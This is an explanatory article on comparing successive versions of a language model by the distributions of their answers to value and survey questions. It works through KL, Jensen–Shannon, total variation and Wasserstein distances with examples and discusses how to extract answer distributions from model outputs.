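# Measuring how far an AI model's answers to value questions shift between versions: KL, Jensen–Shannon, total variation and Wasserstein distance

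## What is compared when two versions of a model answer the same value questions

Companies that run AI assistants replace the underlying large language models every few months, and a new model may answer questions about abortion, immigration or the death penalty differently from its predecessor. One way to check is to ask both models the same questions and compute how far apart their answers are. Researchers mostly use one of four measures: the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, total variation and the Wasserstein distance. Each is a divergence in the broad sense, meaning that it is zero when the two models give each answer with the same frequency and positive otherwise.

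Value questions call for a judgement about what is good, right or preferable. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from factual questions with an example about immigration. Whether a country should close its gates is a value question, while what the current immigration rate is has a factual answer. Because a value question has no answer key, an accuracy score can't measure a change between versions, so the versions' answers have to be compared with each other.

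### Why one answer per version is not enough

The World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries about their beliefs, asks whether employers should put a country's own people ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce. Score the answers from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), and suppose that an old version of a model, A, and a new version, B, give them with these probabilities:

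| | 1 strongly agree | 2 agree | 3 neither | 4 disagree | 5 strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (old) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Version B (new) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. Each row is an answer distribution, which is the set of probabilities that a model version gives each possible answer to one question. Version B agrees more than version A, because it chooses one of the first two options with probability 0.50, against 0.30 for A, and its average score is 2.6, against 3.0 for A.

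Asking each version the question once will probably reveal nothing about how their answers have shifted. The two versions' answers differ with probability 0.77, but two answers from version A alone differ with probability 0.74. In 28% of these single-answer comparisons, B's answer is further toward disagreement than A's, so the change appears to go in the wrong direction.

The variation arises because software draws each token (a word or a fragment of one) at random, using the probabilities the model assigns to every token that could come next. A single response is therefore one realization of a random variable, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) put it in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. They call for many repetitions before anyone describes how a model behaves.

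A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. According to the programming site Real Python, the software divides the model's raw scores for the candidate tokens by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. If version A answers with a single digit and has the distribution above at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 it gives roughly (0.04, 0.15, 0.62, 0.15, 0.04). All four measures would be above zero when comparing these two distributions, even though the model has not changed. Identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

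Real answer distributions are often narrower than A and B. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare, put seven rating-scale questions to 19 model configurations, ten times in each condition. Depending on the question, a model's most common answer had a median share of 63% to 84%, compared with 40% in A. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score presidential actions from −5 to +5, and repeated each prompt immediately in a fresh chat. The two scores differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. They had opposite signs in under 1% of pairs for the Claude models and almost 4% for Gemini.

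Sometimes a model's answers to a question don't vary at all. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) covers 100 combinations of an opinion-survey question and a persona (a description of a person for the model to imitate). In 57 of them, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls. One call would be enough in such cases, but nobody knows beforehand which questions they involve, and the answers may start to vary after an update.

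Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, hold that a model's expression of values is a distribution rather than a fixed point, and on that basis they put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. Their most striking evidence of instability is that over half of the test items drew inconsistent answers across five runs. This supports their position less than it seems to, because the task was to predict emojis, which is quite different from moral judgement.

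An average score is simpler than five probabilities, but it doesn't show how the answers are spread. A version that strongly agrees half the time and strongly disagrees the other half averages 3.0, the same as A. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) pairs its mean endorsement score with the Jensen–Shannon divergence for this reason.

### Model versions, checkpoints and post-training

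A model version is a model as it stands at one moment. It can be a public release or a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from a given point in training.

Many of the checkpoints of interest come from post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

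The boundaries between these stages are loose, since some preference optimization uses reinforcement learning, and the order varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists several open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. OLMo 2 7B went through the three stages in the order above. Apertus 1.5 8B had a round of reinforcement learning before preference optimization, and one branch of the model family in *Olmo 3* (2025) goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

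Anyone can question both versions again if the checkpoints are open. This is harder with commercial models, partly because a public name may be an alias. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol", so a careful record gives the specific name. Changes are even harder to see in consumer chat apps. Vasilyev identified three changes within one month in the services behind the chatbots, each of which shifted the scores and left little or no trace in the interface.

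Old versions also become unavailable. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, though Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model (*Model deprecations*). On September 30, for example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) gave November 30 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left two months to collect that version's answers as a baseline.

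### Where the questions come from

Two question sets that recur in this work are OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 US polls by the Pew Research Center on subjects such as privacy, health and political views. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, an international set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 come from the World Values Survey, including the one about scarce jobs.

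Both teams wanted to compare models with people, not with earlier versions of the same model. Every question therefore comes with human answers, which can serve as a fixed reference distribution for measuring each version.

Bhatia and colleagues made the third set, V-PRISM, to follow models through training. It has 550 open-ended questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, climate change and the death penalty. The team started with 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rephrase prompts as questions and remove those with only one perspective. The model being tested answers in its own words, which is closer to how people use assistants, but its replies then have to be sorted, a step the surveys avoid.

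### The procedure in order

Garcia-Lorite and Merino set out a recipe for studying how one model reacts to different prompts. To compare versions, one holds the prompt still and changes the model:

1. Fix the questions, their wording, the order of the options and the sampling settings.
2. Collect answers from both versions, starting a new conversation each time so that no earlier answer colours the next.
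3. Sort the answers into categories, for instance support, neutral, oppose and refuse.
4. Compute a divergence between the two answer distributions for each question.
5. Average the divergences over all questions.
6. Compare the result with the noise floor, which is the divergence between two samples of answers from the same unchanged model.

Both versions need to be asked the questions under the same conditions. In Vasilyev's data, scores for presidential actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than within the same day. The most likely cause is that the items appeared in a new random order each day. Model settings can also limit a comparison. Anthropic warns that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5 if it sets a temperature, so a fair comparison of those two would leave both at the default temperature.

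The second step can be done in two ways. One uses log probabilities, which some providers reveal. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next tokens. Suppose the prompt asks for a digit and the log probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 are −2.41, −1.71, −1.02, −1.71 and −2.41. Raising *e* to these powers gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.18, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09, which add up to 0.90. The remaining 0.10 belongs to tokens that are not answers, such as the first word of a preamble. Dividing each probability by 0.90 gives the distribution of version A from a single call to the model.

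Santurkar and colleagues read their distributions in this way from the letters of the answer options, and they report the probability of a refusal separately. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) use the same method with a seven-point scale for moral dilemmas on seven of their eight models. The eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, exposed no log probabilities, so they asked it each question 20 times at temperature 1.0 and counted the answers. Counting works with any model and is the natural choice for free text, but 20 answers can only produce probabilities in steps of 0.05, and chance alone will move them by a step or two.

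The third step is needed because models rarely repeat their wording. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of how stable the lists in chatbots' answers are, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity many times. At most 0.062% of the pairs of answers had the same text. Without categories, almost every answer would be a separate outcome, and two samples from the same model would look entirely different. For V-PRISM, Bhatia and colleagues draw five answers per question at temperature 0.7 and use GPT-4o to assign each one a stance.

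Calculating a divergence for each question before averaging keeps opposite shifts from canceling. Suppose that B moves toward agreement on one question and equally far toward disagreement on another. If one pools the answers first, the two shifts can cancel, but a divergence for each question counts both. Durmus and colleagues compare a model with a country's population on each question and then average the results. Bhatia and colleagues instead average the stances over the 50 questions on a topic and then subtract one checkpoint's average from the other's. Their figure shows the direction of the shift, which a divergence does not, but opposite movements within a topic can offset each other.

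Two finite samples of answers almost never match exactly, even when they come from the same model. A divergence above zero is therefore not evidence that the model changed until we know the noise floor, which is how large the divergence gets when the model stays the same.

### Expressed answers and underlying values

This procedure compares only what models write in answer to questions. Inferring a model's values from those answers is a further step, and the researchers who built the question sets differ on how far to take it. Bhatia and colleagues treat values as hidden positions that underlie the answers, and stances as the visible signs of those positions. Santurkar and colleagues think language models reflect the opinions of the people who helped make them, rather than having opinions of their own. Durmus and colleagues note that Pew and the World Values Survey wrote their questions for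 people, and that it is unclear whether the questions measure the same thing in a model.

A model's survey answers might shift between versions without any change in how it handles real cases. Vasilyev cites work by Barmettler (2026) in which models' positions on abstract questions did not predict how the same models voted on concrete referenda. A version that has learned to hedge will also pick the middle option more often, and these numbers make that hard to distinguish from a change in values.

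Even if the inference holds, a divergence measures only the size of a change. Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not determine whether a change is desirable. It does not show the direction either. If version B's distribution were reversed to (0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.20), so that it leaned toward disagreement, all four measures would give the same distance from A as before.

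## Four ways to measure the distance between two answer distributions

The four measures differ in what makes the distance between two answer distributions large. The KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences depend on the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities for each answer. Total variation depends on how much probability moves between answers, and the Wasserstein distance also depends on how far it moves along the scale.

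Versions A and B from the question about scarce jobs show the difference. A gives the five answers, ordered from strongly agree to strongly disagree, probabilities of (0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10), and B gives them (0.20, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10). In the formulas, P and Q are any two distributions over the same K options, P(i) is the probability of option i under P, and Σ is a sum over the options.

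### KL divergence

Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, generalized Claude Shannon's mathematical definition of information. Their problem, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, was discrimination, which means telling two statistical populations apart. Comparing model versions is much the same problem, with answers as the data. The formula is:

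KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

For each option, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the probabilities of the first distribution. With B first:

0.20 ln 2 + 0.30 ln 1.5 + 0.30 ln 0.75 + 0.10 ln 0.5 + 0.10 ln 1 = 0.105

The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural and the bit if they have base 2. One bit is 0.693 nats, so 0.105 nats is 0.151 bits.

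Each logarithm is the weight of evidence that one answer provides. "Strongly agree" is twice as likely from B as from A, so seeing it doubles the odds that the answers come from B, while "disagree" halves them. If the answers come from B, the evidence for B grows by 0.105 nats per answer on average. KL divergences add up over independent observations, as Gibbs and Su (2002) note in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a survey of ten such measures. Forty-four independent answers from B therefore provide about 4.6 nats of evidence on average, enough to turn even odds into 100 to 1.

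KL divergence depends on which version comes first. With A first, the result is 0.103 nats instead of 0.105. The gap is tiny here but can be enormous for other pairs, so a reported KL divergence means little without the order of the versions.

Because the formula uses ratios, it is very sensitive to changes in rare answers. Suppose a model's refusals rise from 0.1% of its answers to 1%. The KL divergence of the new version from the old is 0.014 nats. If the share of "support" rises by the same 0.9 points, from 50% to 50.9%, the divergence is 0.00016 nats, almost 90 times smaller. This sensitivity is useful if the rare answer is one a developer worries about, such as approval of political violence. Otherwise, it lets a few odd answers dominate the result.

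When an answer has zero probability in the second distribution but not in the first, the ratio has zero in its denominator and the whole divergence is infinite by the usual convention, as Gibbs and Su explain. Zeros are common when researchers count answers. If version A answers "strongly disagree" a tenth of the time, a sample of twenty answers still has a 12% chance of containing none. A model that always gives the same answer produces zeros for every other option.

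The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small number to every count before computing the probabilities. Suppose 20 answers from A are spread over the five options as (2, 4, 9, 5, 0) and 20 answers from B as (4, 6, 6, 2, 2). Without smoothing, the KL divergence is infinite with B first and 0.26 nats with A first. With B first, adding 1 to every count gives 0.15 nats, adding 0.5 gives 0.21, and adding 0.01 gives 0.58. The largest of these is almost four times the smallest, although only the constant has changed.

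Mixing a little of the first distribution into the second also removes the second's zeros wherever the first is nonzero. Nielsen (2019), in *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, calls this skewing and notes that it has worked better than plain KL divergence in some language tasks. The result still depends on how much is mixed in. Mixing 1% of B's observed distribution into A's gives 0.51 nats for the same 40 answers.

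### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the zeros by comparing both distributions with their midpoint. The documentation of a software package, infomeasure's *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)*, traces it to a 1991 paper by Lin. If M is the midpoint, with M(i) = (P(i) + Q(i)) / 2, then:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The midpoint of A and B is (0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10). The KL divergence from the midpoint is 0.0258 nats for A and 0.0254 nats for B. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is their average, 0.026 nats or 0.037 bits, and it stays the same if A and B are swapped. The midpoint gives some probability to every answer that either version gives, so the formula never divides by zero. The 40 answers that caused a division by zero in the KL divergence give a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.072 nats without smoothing.

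Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose a version and shows you one of its answers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information that the answer gives you about the toss. For A and B, this is 0.037 bits. The toss holds only one bit of information, so the divergence can't exceed one bit, or 0.693 nats. According to Nielsen, it reaches that limit when the two distributions have no answers in common, since one answer is then enough to identify the version.

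The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.19 for A and B with base-2 logarithms. Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, introduced a bounded metric closely related to the divergence, and Nielsen cites them for the result that the square root is a metric. A metric obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

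This property matters when tracking a model over several releases. Suppose one version always supports a policy, the next supports it half the time and opposes it otherwise, and a third always opposes it. Each update has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.31 bits, but the divergence between the first and third versions is 1 bit, more than the two updates combined. Taking square roots gives 0.56 for each update and 1 for the full change, so the two updates now add up to at least the full change.

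The choice between KL and Jensen–Shannon can determine whether a model looks much worse than a baseline or about the same. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) compares language models' probabilities with 100 human judgements on each of several thousand reasoning items. In one set of 1,532 items, the task was to choose the more likely of two explanations. The early language model BERT-base had an average KL divergence of 3.80 from the human judgements, about nine times the 0.41 of a baseline that gave both explanations equal probability. But the Jensen–Shannon distances were almost identical, at 0.3209 for BERT-base and 0.3205 for the baseline. With natural logarithms, a KL divergence of 3.80 over two options is possible only if the model gives one of them a probability of about 2% or less. BERT-base was probably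 very confident on items where people disagreed, and KL divergence is very large in such cases.

### Total variation

Total variation adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

Four of the five probabilities differ by 0.10 between A and B, and the fifth is the same, so the total variation is 0.40 / 2 = 0.20. This means one fifth of the probability has to move to turn A into B. Halving the sum avoids counting the moved probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. Total variation has no unit and runs from 0 to 1. Gibbs and Su warn that some authors leave out the halving, which doubles every value.

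Total variation distance is also the largest gap in probability that grouping the answers can produce. B gives one of the two agreeing answers with probability 0.50 and A with probability 0.30. This gap of 0.20 is the largest that any division of the five options into two groups produces.

Total variation is therefore the largest advantage you can have in guessing which version gave an answer, where advantage means the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. In the game with the coin, the best strategy is to guess B after "strongly agree" or "agree" and A after "neither" or "disagree". Either guess will do after "strongly disagree", because both versions give that answer equally often. This strategy is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% of the time, and the difference, 0.20, is the total variation. In general, the best success rate from a single answer is ½ + ½ TV.

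Gibbs and Su also describe total variation as the smallest possible chance of a mismatch between paired answers from the two distributions. Independent answers from A and B differ 77% of the time, but only 20% of pairs would differ if the answers were paired to agree as often as the two distributions allow. Total variation therefore removes the variation that both versions share, at least when the probabilities are exact and not estimated from a few answers.

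Total variation ignores how the differences are spread over the options. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions with an even one that gives each of ten options a probability of 0.10. The first puts 0.20 on each of five options. The second puts 0.60 on one option and 0.10 on each of four more. Both have a total variation of 0.50 from the even distribution, but their KL divergences from it are 0.69 and 1.08 nats. Total variation can therefore give the same score to a version that concentrates its answers on one option and a version that drops half the options and treats the rest equally.

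### Wasserstein distance

None of the three measures so far uses the order of the options. Shuffling the five columns the same way for both versions would not change the results. This discards information when the options form a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Suppose version A moves 0.20 of its probability from "neither" to either "agree" or "strongly agree". The total variation is 0.20 in both cases. The KL divergence from A is 0.14 nats in the first case and 0.19 nats in the second, but only because "strongly agree" was the rarer answer to begin with, not because it is further from "neither".

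Santurkar and colleagues object to KL and total variation on these grounds. In their example, everyone in a population answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" are then equally far from the population according to either measure. They chose the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the least total movement, counted in steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. (The form in common use is Wasserstein-1, which counts steps without squaring them.)

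On an ordered scale there is no need to search for the cheapest way of moving the probability. Cumulative sums give the answer directly. Let F_P(i) be the probability that P gives option i or any option before it. Then:

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(i) − F_Q(i)|, for i from 1 to K − 1

| | Option 1 | Options 1–2 | Options 1–3 | Options 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Version B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
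| Difference | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

Each difference is the amount of probability that has to cross one boundary between neighbouring options. For example, A gives one of the first two options with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.50, so 0.20 has to cross the boundary between "agree" and "neither". The amounts crossing all the boundaries add up to 0.40 steps. For the two moves away from "neither", the Wasserstein distance is 0.20 steps if the probability goes to "agree" and 0.40 if it goes to "strongly agree".

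The distance ranges from 0 to K − 1, so the maximum on a five-point scale is four steps. Santurkar and colleagues divide by this maximum so that they can average over questions with different numbers of options. After this division, A and B are 0.10 apart.

The average scores of A and B, 3.0 and 2.6, also differ by 0.40. The Wasserstein distance equals the difference in averages whenever all the movement goes in the same direction along the scale, and is larger when the movement goes in both directions. For example, a version that strongly agrees half the time and strongly disagrees the other half has the same average as A, but its Wasserstein distance from A is 1.2 steps.

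Wasserstein distance assumes that the options have an order and that the spacing between them is meaningful. The options are usually assigned consecutive whole numbers, which makes the step from "strongly agree" to "agree" as long as the step from "agree" to "neither". Someone who thinks the second step matters more could place the five options at 1, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 5, which would raise the distance between A and B from 0.40 to 0.50. For a question about which problem a government should tackle first, any order of the options would be arbitrary, so the distance would be arbitrary too.

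Refusals don't fit on the scale either, so Santurkar and colleagues treat them separately. When a question's last option is a hedge such as "about the same", they place it at the average position of the other options. This is sensible, but it can hide a change in answers. With three ordered options at 1, 2 and 3, the hedge is also placed at 2, so a version that switched completely from the middle option to the hedge would have a Wasserstein distance of zero from its predecessor.

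*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) calls the normalized score from Santurkar and colleagues the standard metric in the field. That is an exaggeration, since Jensen–Shannon remains common. The study had three models answer World Values Survey questions in the role of people from different countries, then used the score to compare their answers with those of real respondents. The largest mismatch for any model and country was 0.436, for the Chinese model Qwen3-4B in the role of Chinese people. On average, the model's answers would have to move about 44% of the length of the scale to match those of the respondents.

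They also trained another model, Bielik-11B, on the five groups of people it had matched worst, which reduced its mismatch by 16.8%. This figure comes from comparing each version with a population, not with each other. Because the Wasserstein distance is a metric, the two versions must be at least as far apart as the difference between their distances from the same population. If the old version is 0.40 from a population and the new one 0.30, the two versions are at least 0.10 apart, and possibly much more.

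### Converting one measure into another

The measures don't determine one another, but each limits what the others can be. This helps when one study reports total variation and another reports KL. The best-known limit is Pinsker's inequality, which Gibbs and Su credit to Kullback. With KL in nats:

2 × TV² ≤ KL

For A and B, this is 0.08 ≤ 0.103. The inequality also means that when the KL divergence is 0.103 nats, the total variation is at most 0.23. A small total variation doesn't limit the KL divergence, however. If an answer appears for the first time, with a probability of one in a thousand, the total variation can be only 0.001 while the KL divergence is infinite.

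Jensen–Shannon is easier to convert because total variation limits it from both sides:

½ × TV² ≤ JS in nats, and JS in bits ≤ TV

The lower limit follows from applying Pinsker's inequality to the midpoint, whose total variation from each version is half that between the versions. The upper limit follows from splitting each distribution into the part that both versions share and the rest. An answer from the shared part carries no information about which version gave it, and an answer from the rest carries at most one bit. Since the rest has probability TV, an answer carries at most TV bits on average. For A and B, the divergence is 0.026 nats, above the lower limit of 0.020 nats, or equivalently 0.037 bits, below the upper limit of 0.20 bits. If a paper reports only a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.037 bits, readers can infer that the total variation is between 0.037 and 0.23, which is quite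 a wide range.

For K options one step apart, Gibbs and Su give a relation that works out as:

TV ≤ W ≤ (K − 1) × TV

Any probability that moves travels at least one step and at most K − 1, so W lies between TV and (K − 1) × TV. For A and B, this is 0.20 ≤ 0.40 ≤ 0.80. The ratio W / TV is the average number of steps that the moving probability travels, which is two here. With only two options, the Wasserstein distance and total variation are the same.

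A study's conclusions can depend on whether it uses total variation or Wasserstein distance. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had models answer 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, each with four ordered options, and compared the answers with those of the US public and six groups within it. Their baseline was a uniform distribution, which gives every option the same probability. The base models (those without post-training) were closer to the human answers than the baseline was in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation.

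This happened with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. Its average total variation from the human answers was 0.274, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.271, but its Wasserstein distance was 0.443 steps, far better than the baseline's 0.582. Dividing the Wasserstein distance by the total variation suggests that the model's misplaced probability was about 1.6 steps from where it belonged, compared with 2.1 steps for the baseline. A study needs both measures to see that the model misplaced about as much probability as the baseline but put more of it near the right answers.

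### More than two versions

The Jensen–Shannon divergence can also measure how much a model's answers varied over a whole series of releases. In this case, it replaces the midpoint with the average of all the versions' distributions and takes the mean of each version's KL divergence from that average. For n versions, the maximum is log n, according to infomeasure's documentation.

Suppose a third version, C, has probabilities (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10). The KL divergence from the average of all three versions is 0.069 nats for A, 0.007 for B and 0.047 for C, and the mean of these values is 0.041. The separate values are also worth reporting because they show that B is close to the average and that A differs from it most.

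Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested whether a model takes the same position when the wording, language or form of a question changes, but their formula works equally well for a set of versions. They use the centroid instead of the average distribution, and report the average divergence from it. The centroid is the distribution with the smallest average Jensen–Shannon divergence from all the others, and Nielsen describes a way of finding it by repeated approximation. Moore and colleagues also mention a simpler option, averaging the divergences of all the pairs.

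For A, B and C, the three methods give very different numbers:

- the mean KL divergence from the average distribution is 0.041 nats
- the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence of the three pairs is 0.031 nats
- the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence from the centroid is about 0.010 nats

Authors can reasonably call any of these a Jensen–Shannon divergence for several distributions, so values are comparable only if they come from the same method. All three also ignore the order of the releases. A model that moved from A to B to C would score the same as one that moved from A to C and then back to B. The distances between successive versions, and between each version and the oldest, are more useful for tracking change over time.

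### The trouble with "JSD"

Even for two distributions, "JSD" can refer to at least four numbers. Some authors use it for the divergence and others for its square root, and either can be calculated with natural or base-2 logarithms. Nie and colleagues use "JSD" for the square root, while Drost's R function JSD returns the divergence. The jensenshannon function in the Python library SciPy returns the square root and has an optional setting for the base of the logarithm.

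| Meaning of "JSD" | A and B | (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) | No answers in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence in nats | 0.026 | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| Divergence in bits | 0.037 | 0.311 | 1 |
| Square root of the value in nats | 0.160 | 0.465 | 0.833 |
| Square root of the value in bits | 0.192 | 0.558 | 1 |

The largest value for A and B is more than seven times the smallest. A reader who saw a "JSD" of 0.19 in one paper and 0.026 in another might conclude that one model had changed far more, even though both values could come from the same pair of answer distributions.

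A paper's formula doesn't always show which version of a measure was computed. Moore and colleagues print the formula for the divergence, without a square root, and give its range as 0 to 1, which implies base-2 logarithms. But they report maximum values of about 0.46 for two answer categories and 0.56 for three. For two categories, the most inconsistent case is a complete switch from support to oppose. The centroid is then (0.5, 0.5), and the divergence of each distribution from it is 0.216 nats, or 0.311 bits. The reported 0.46 matches the square root of 0.216. The same calculation for three categories gives 0.318 nats, whose square root is 0.56. The published values are therefore most likely square roots of divergences in nats. This doesn't affect comparisons within the paper, but comparing its values with another study's divergences would be misleading.

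Averaging makes the problem worse, because one can't convert between an average divergence and an average of square roots without the values for each question. Suppose that one question has a divergence of 0 bits and another 0.04 bits. The average divergence is 0.02, and its square root is 0.14, but the average of the two square roots is 0.10. To find out which of the four meanings an unfamiliar program uses, one can give it the distributions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), for which each meaning produces a different number.

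### Choosing a measure

Gibbs and Su recommend choosing a measure whose interpretation fits the problem, and add that using several can provide complementary insights. Computing several takes little extra work, because most of the work is in collecting the answers. On an ordered scale, total variation and the Wasserstein distance together show how much probability moved and how far it moved on average, but not in which direction. Publishing the answer distributions as well lets others compute whichever measure they need.

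| Kind of question | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Total variation | The Wasserstein distance gives the same number |
| Ordered scale, such as strongly agree to strongly disagree | Wasserstein distance, with total variation beside it | A move of three steps counts more than a move of one |
| Unordered options, such as which problem to tackle first | Total variation or Jensen–Shannon | There is no order for the Wasserstein distance to use |
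| Free text in the categories support, neutral, oppose and refuse | Total variation | A refusal has no place on the scale |
| Any question where a rare answer matters most | KL divergence, computed from log probabilities | It reacts to proportional changes, but counted answers often contain zeros |
| The same question for three or more versions | Jensen–Shannon divergence from the average distribution | It gives one number for the whole set |

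## Turning free text into answer categories

All four measures compare probabilities over a fixed list of options, but language models produce text. Researchers get these probabilities in three ways: they read the model's probabilities for the option letters, make it choose from the list many times and count its choices, or let it write freely and have a classifier sort the replies. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for putting questionnaires to language models, supports all three. These methods can give quite different distributions for the same model, so two versions are only comparable if the same method is used for both.

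### Three routes to an answer distribution

Reading the letter probabilities is the cheapest method because it needs only one call, and it captures even options that the model would pick once in a thousand answers. But providers that reveal log probabilities may reveal only a few. OpenAI's interface returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025, *Survey Response Generation*), so it may not report a probability for an unlikely option.

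For models that reason before they answer, Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. These probabilities depend on the reasoning the model happened to write, and another attempt might have led to a different answer, so one has to average over many calls.

In forced choice, researchers prompt the model to pick one of the listed options, and they can use software to block every token that doesn't belong to a valid answer. The drawback is that the model can't hedge or refuse unless the list includes an option for it. Free text allows both, but the result also depends on the classifier that assigns each answer to a category. Bhatia and colleagues use GPT-4o for this.

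Ahnert and colleagues compared eight variants of these routes in 32 million simulated survey answers from ten open models. Each model predicted how a described person would answer a political question. They listed the options in the original and the reversed order, with and without index letters, and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 for forced choice and 0.76 for classified free text. If a researcher reorders the options between two measurements, first-token probabilities are therefore the most likely to shift even if the model has not changed.

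The team recommends against token probabilities, partly because they often matched real populations worst. On vote choice in the 2016 US election, however, plain first-token probabilities came closer to the real distributions than forced choice or classified free text did. The task was to imitate voters, and the team leaves open whether the results apply to questions about a model's own positions.

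Many researchers sample at temperature zero, where a model gives its most likely answer each time. Each version then has all its probability on one option. The total variation for a question is 0 if the two versions give the same answer and 1 if they don't, so the average over all questions is simply the share of questions whose answer flipped. If 14 of 200 answers flip, the average total variation is 0.07. (KL divergence is useless here, because a single flip makes it infinite.)

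The share of flips can overstate or understate how far a model's answers shift. Suppose a question has only two answers, support and oppose. A model that goes from 51% support to 49% has flipped, although the total variation distance is only 0.02. A model that goes from 95% support to 55% hasn't flipped, although the distance is 0.40.

### When the first token is not the answer

The classic evidence against using letter probabilities comes from *My Answer is C* (2024), in which Wang, Ma and colleagues put 414 OpinionQA questions to six chat models, ten times each with the options shuffled. They compared the option whose letter had the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its written reply. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the two differed in 66.2% of cases. That model refused about half the questions, which explains much of the mismatch, but a considerable share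 had other causes.

The prompt was one cause. When the instructions included "C" as a sample answer, the first-token method selected C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% without the sample. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

A reply can also begin with a valid letter that isn't the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which the first-token method would count as A.

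These were small or early chat models, and the mismatch was already much lower for the largest Llama 2 model, at 13.3%. The mismatch also matters less when a model reliably starts its reply with the letter of its answer. In *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), shuffling the options of knowledge questions changed the first-token answers of Gemma 7B and Llama 2 much more than their written answers. Mistral 7B's first token disagreed with its text only 10% of the time, and its answers were equally stable by either method.

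But newer models can still go wrong in this way, and the usual calculation hides it. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asks how many of 100 readers would get the question right, and permits only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as an answer. In 118 of 120 cases, the most likely first token from Qwen3-4B was a letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question. The median combined probability of the five permitted numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵.

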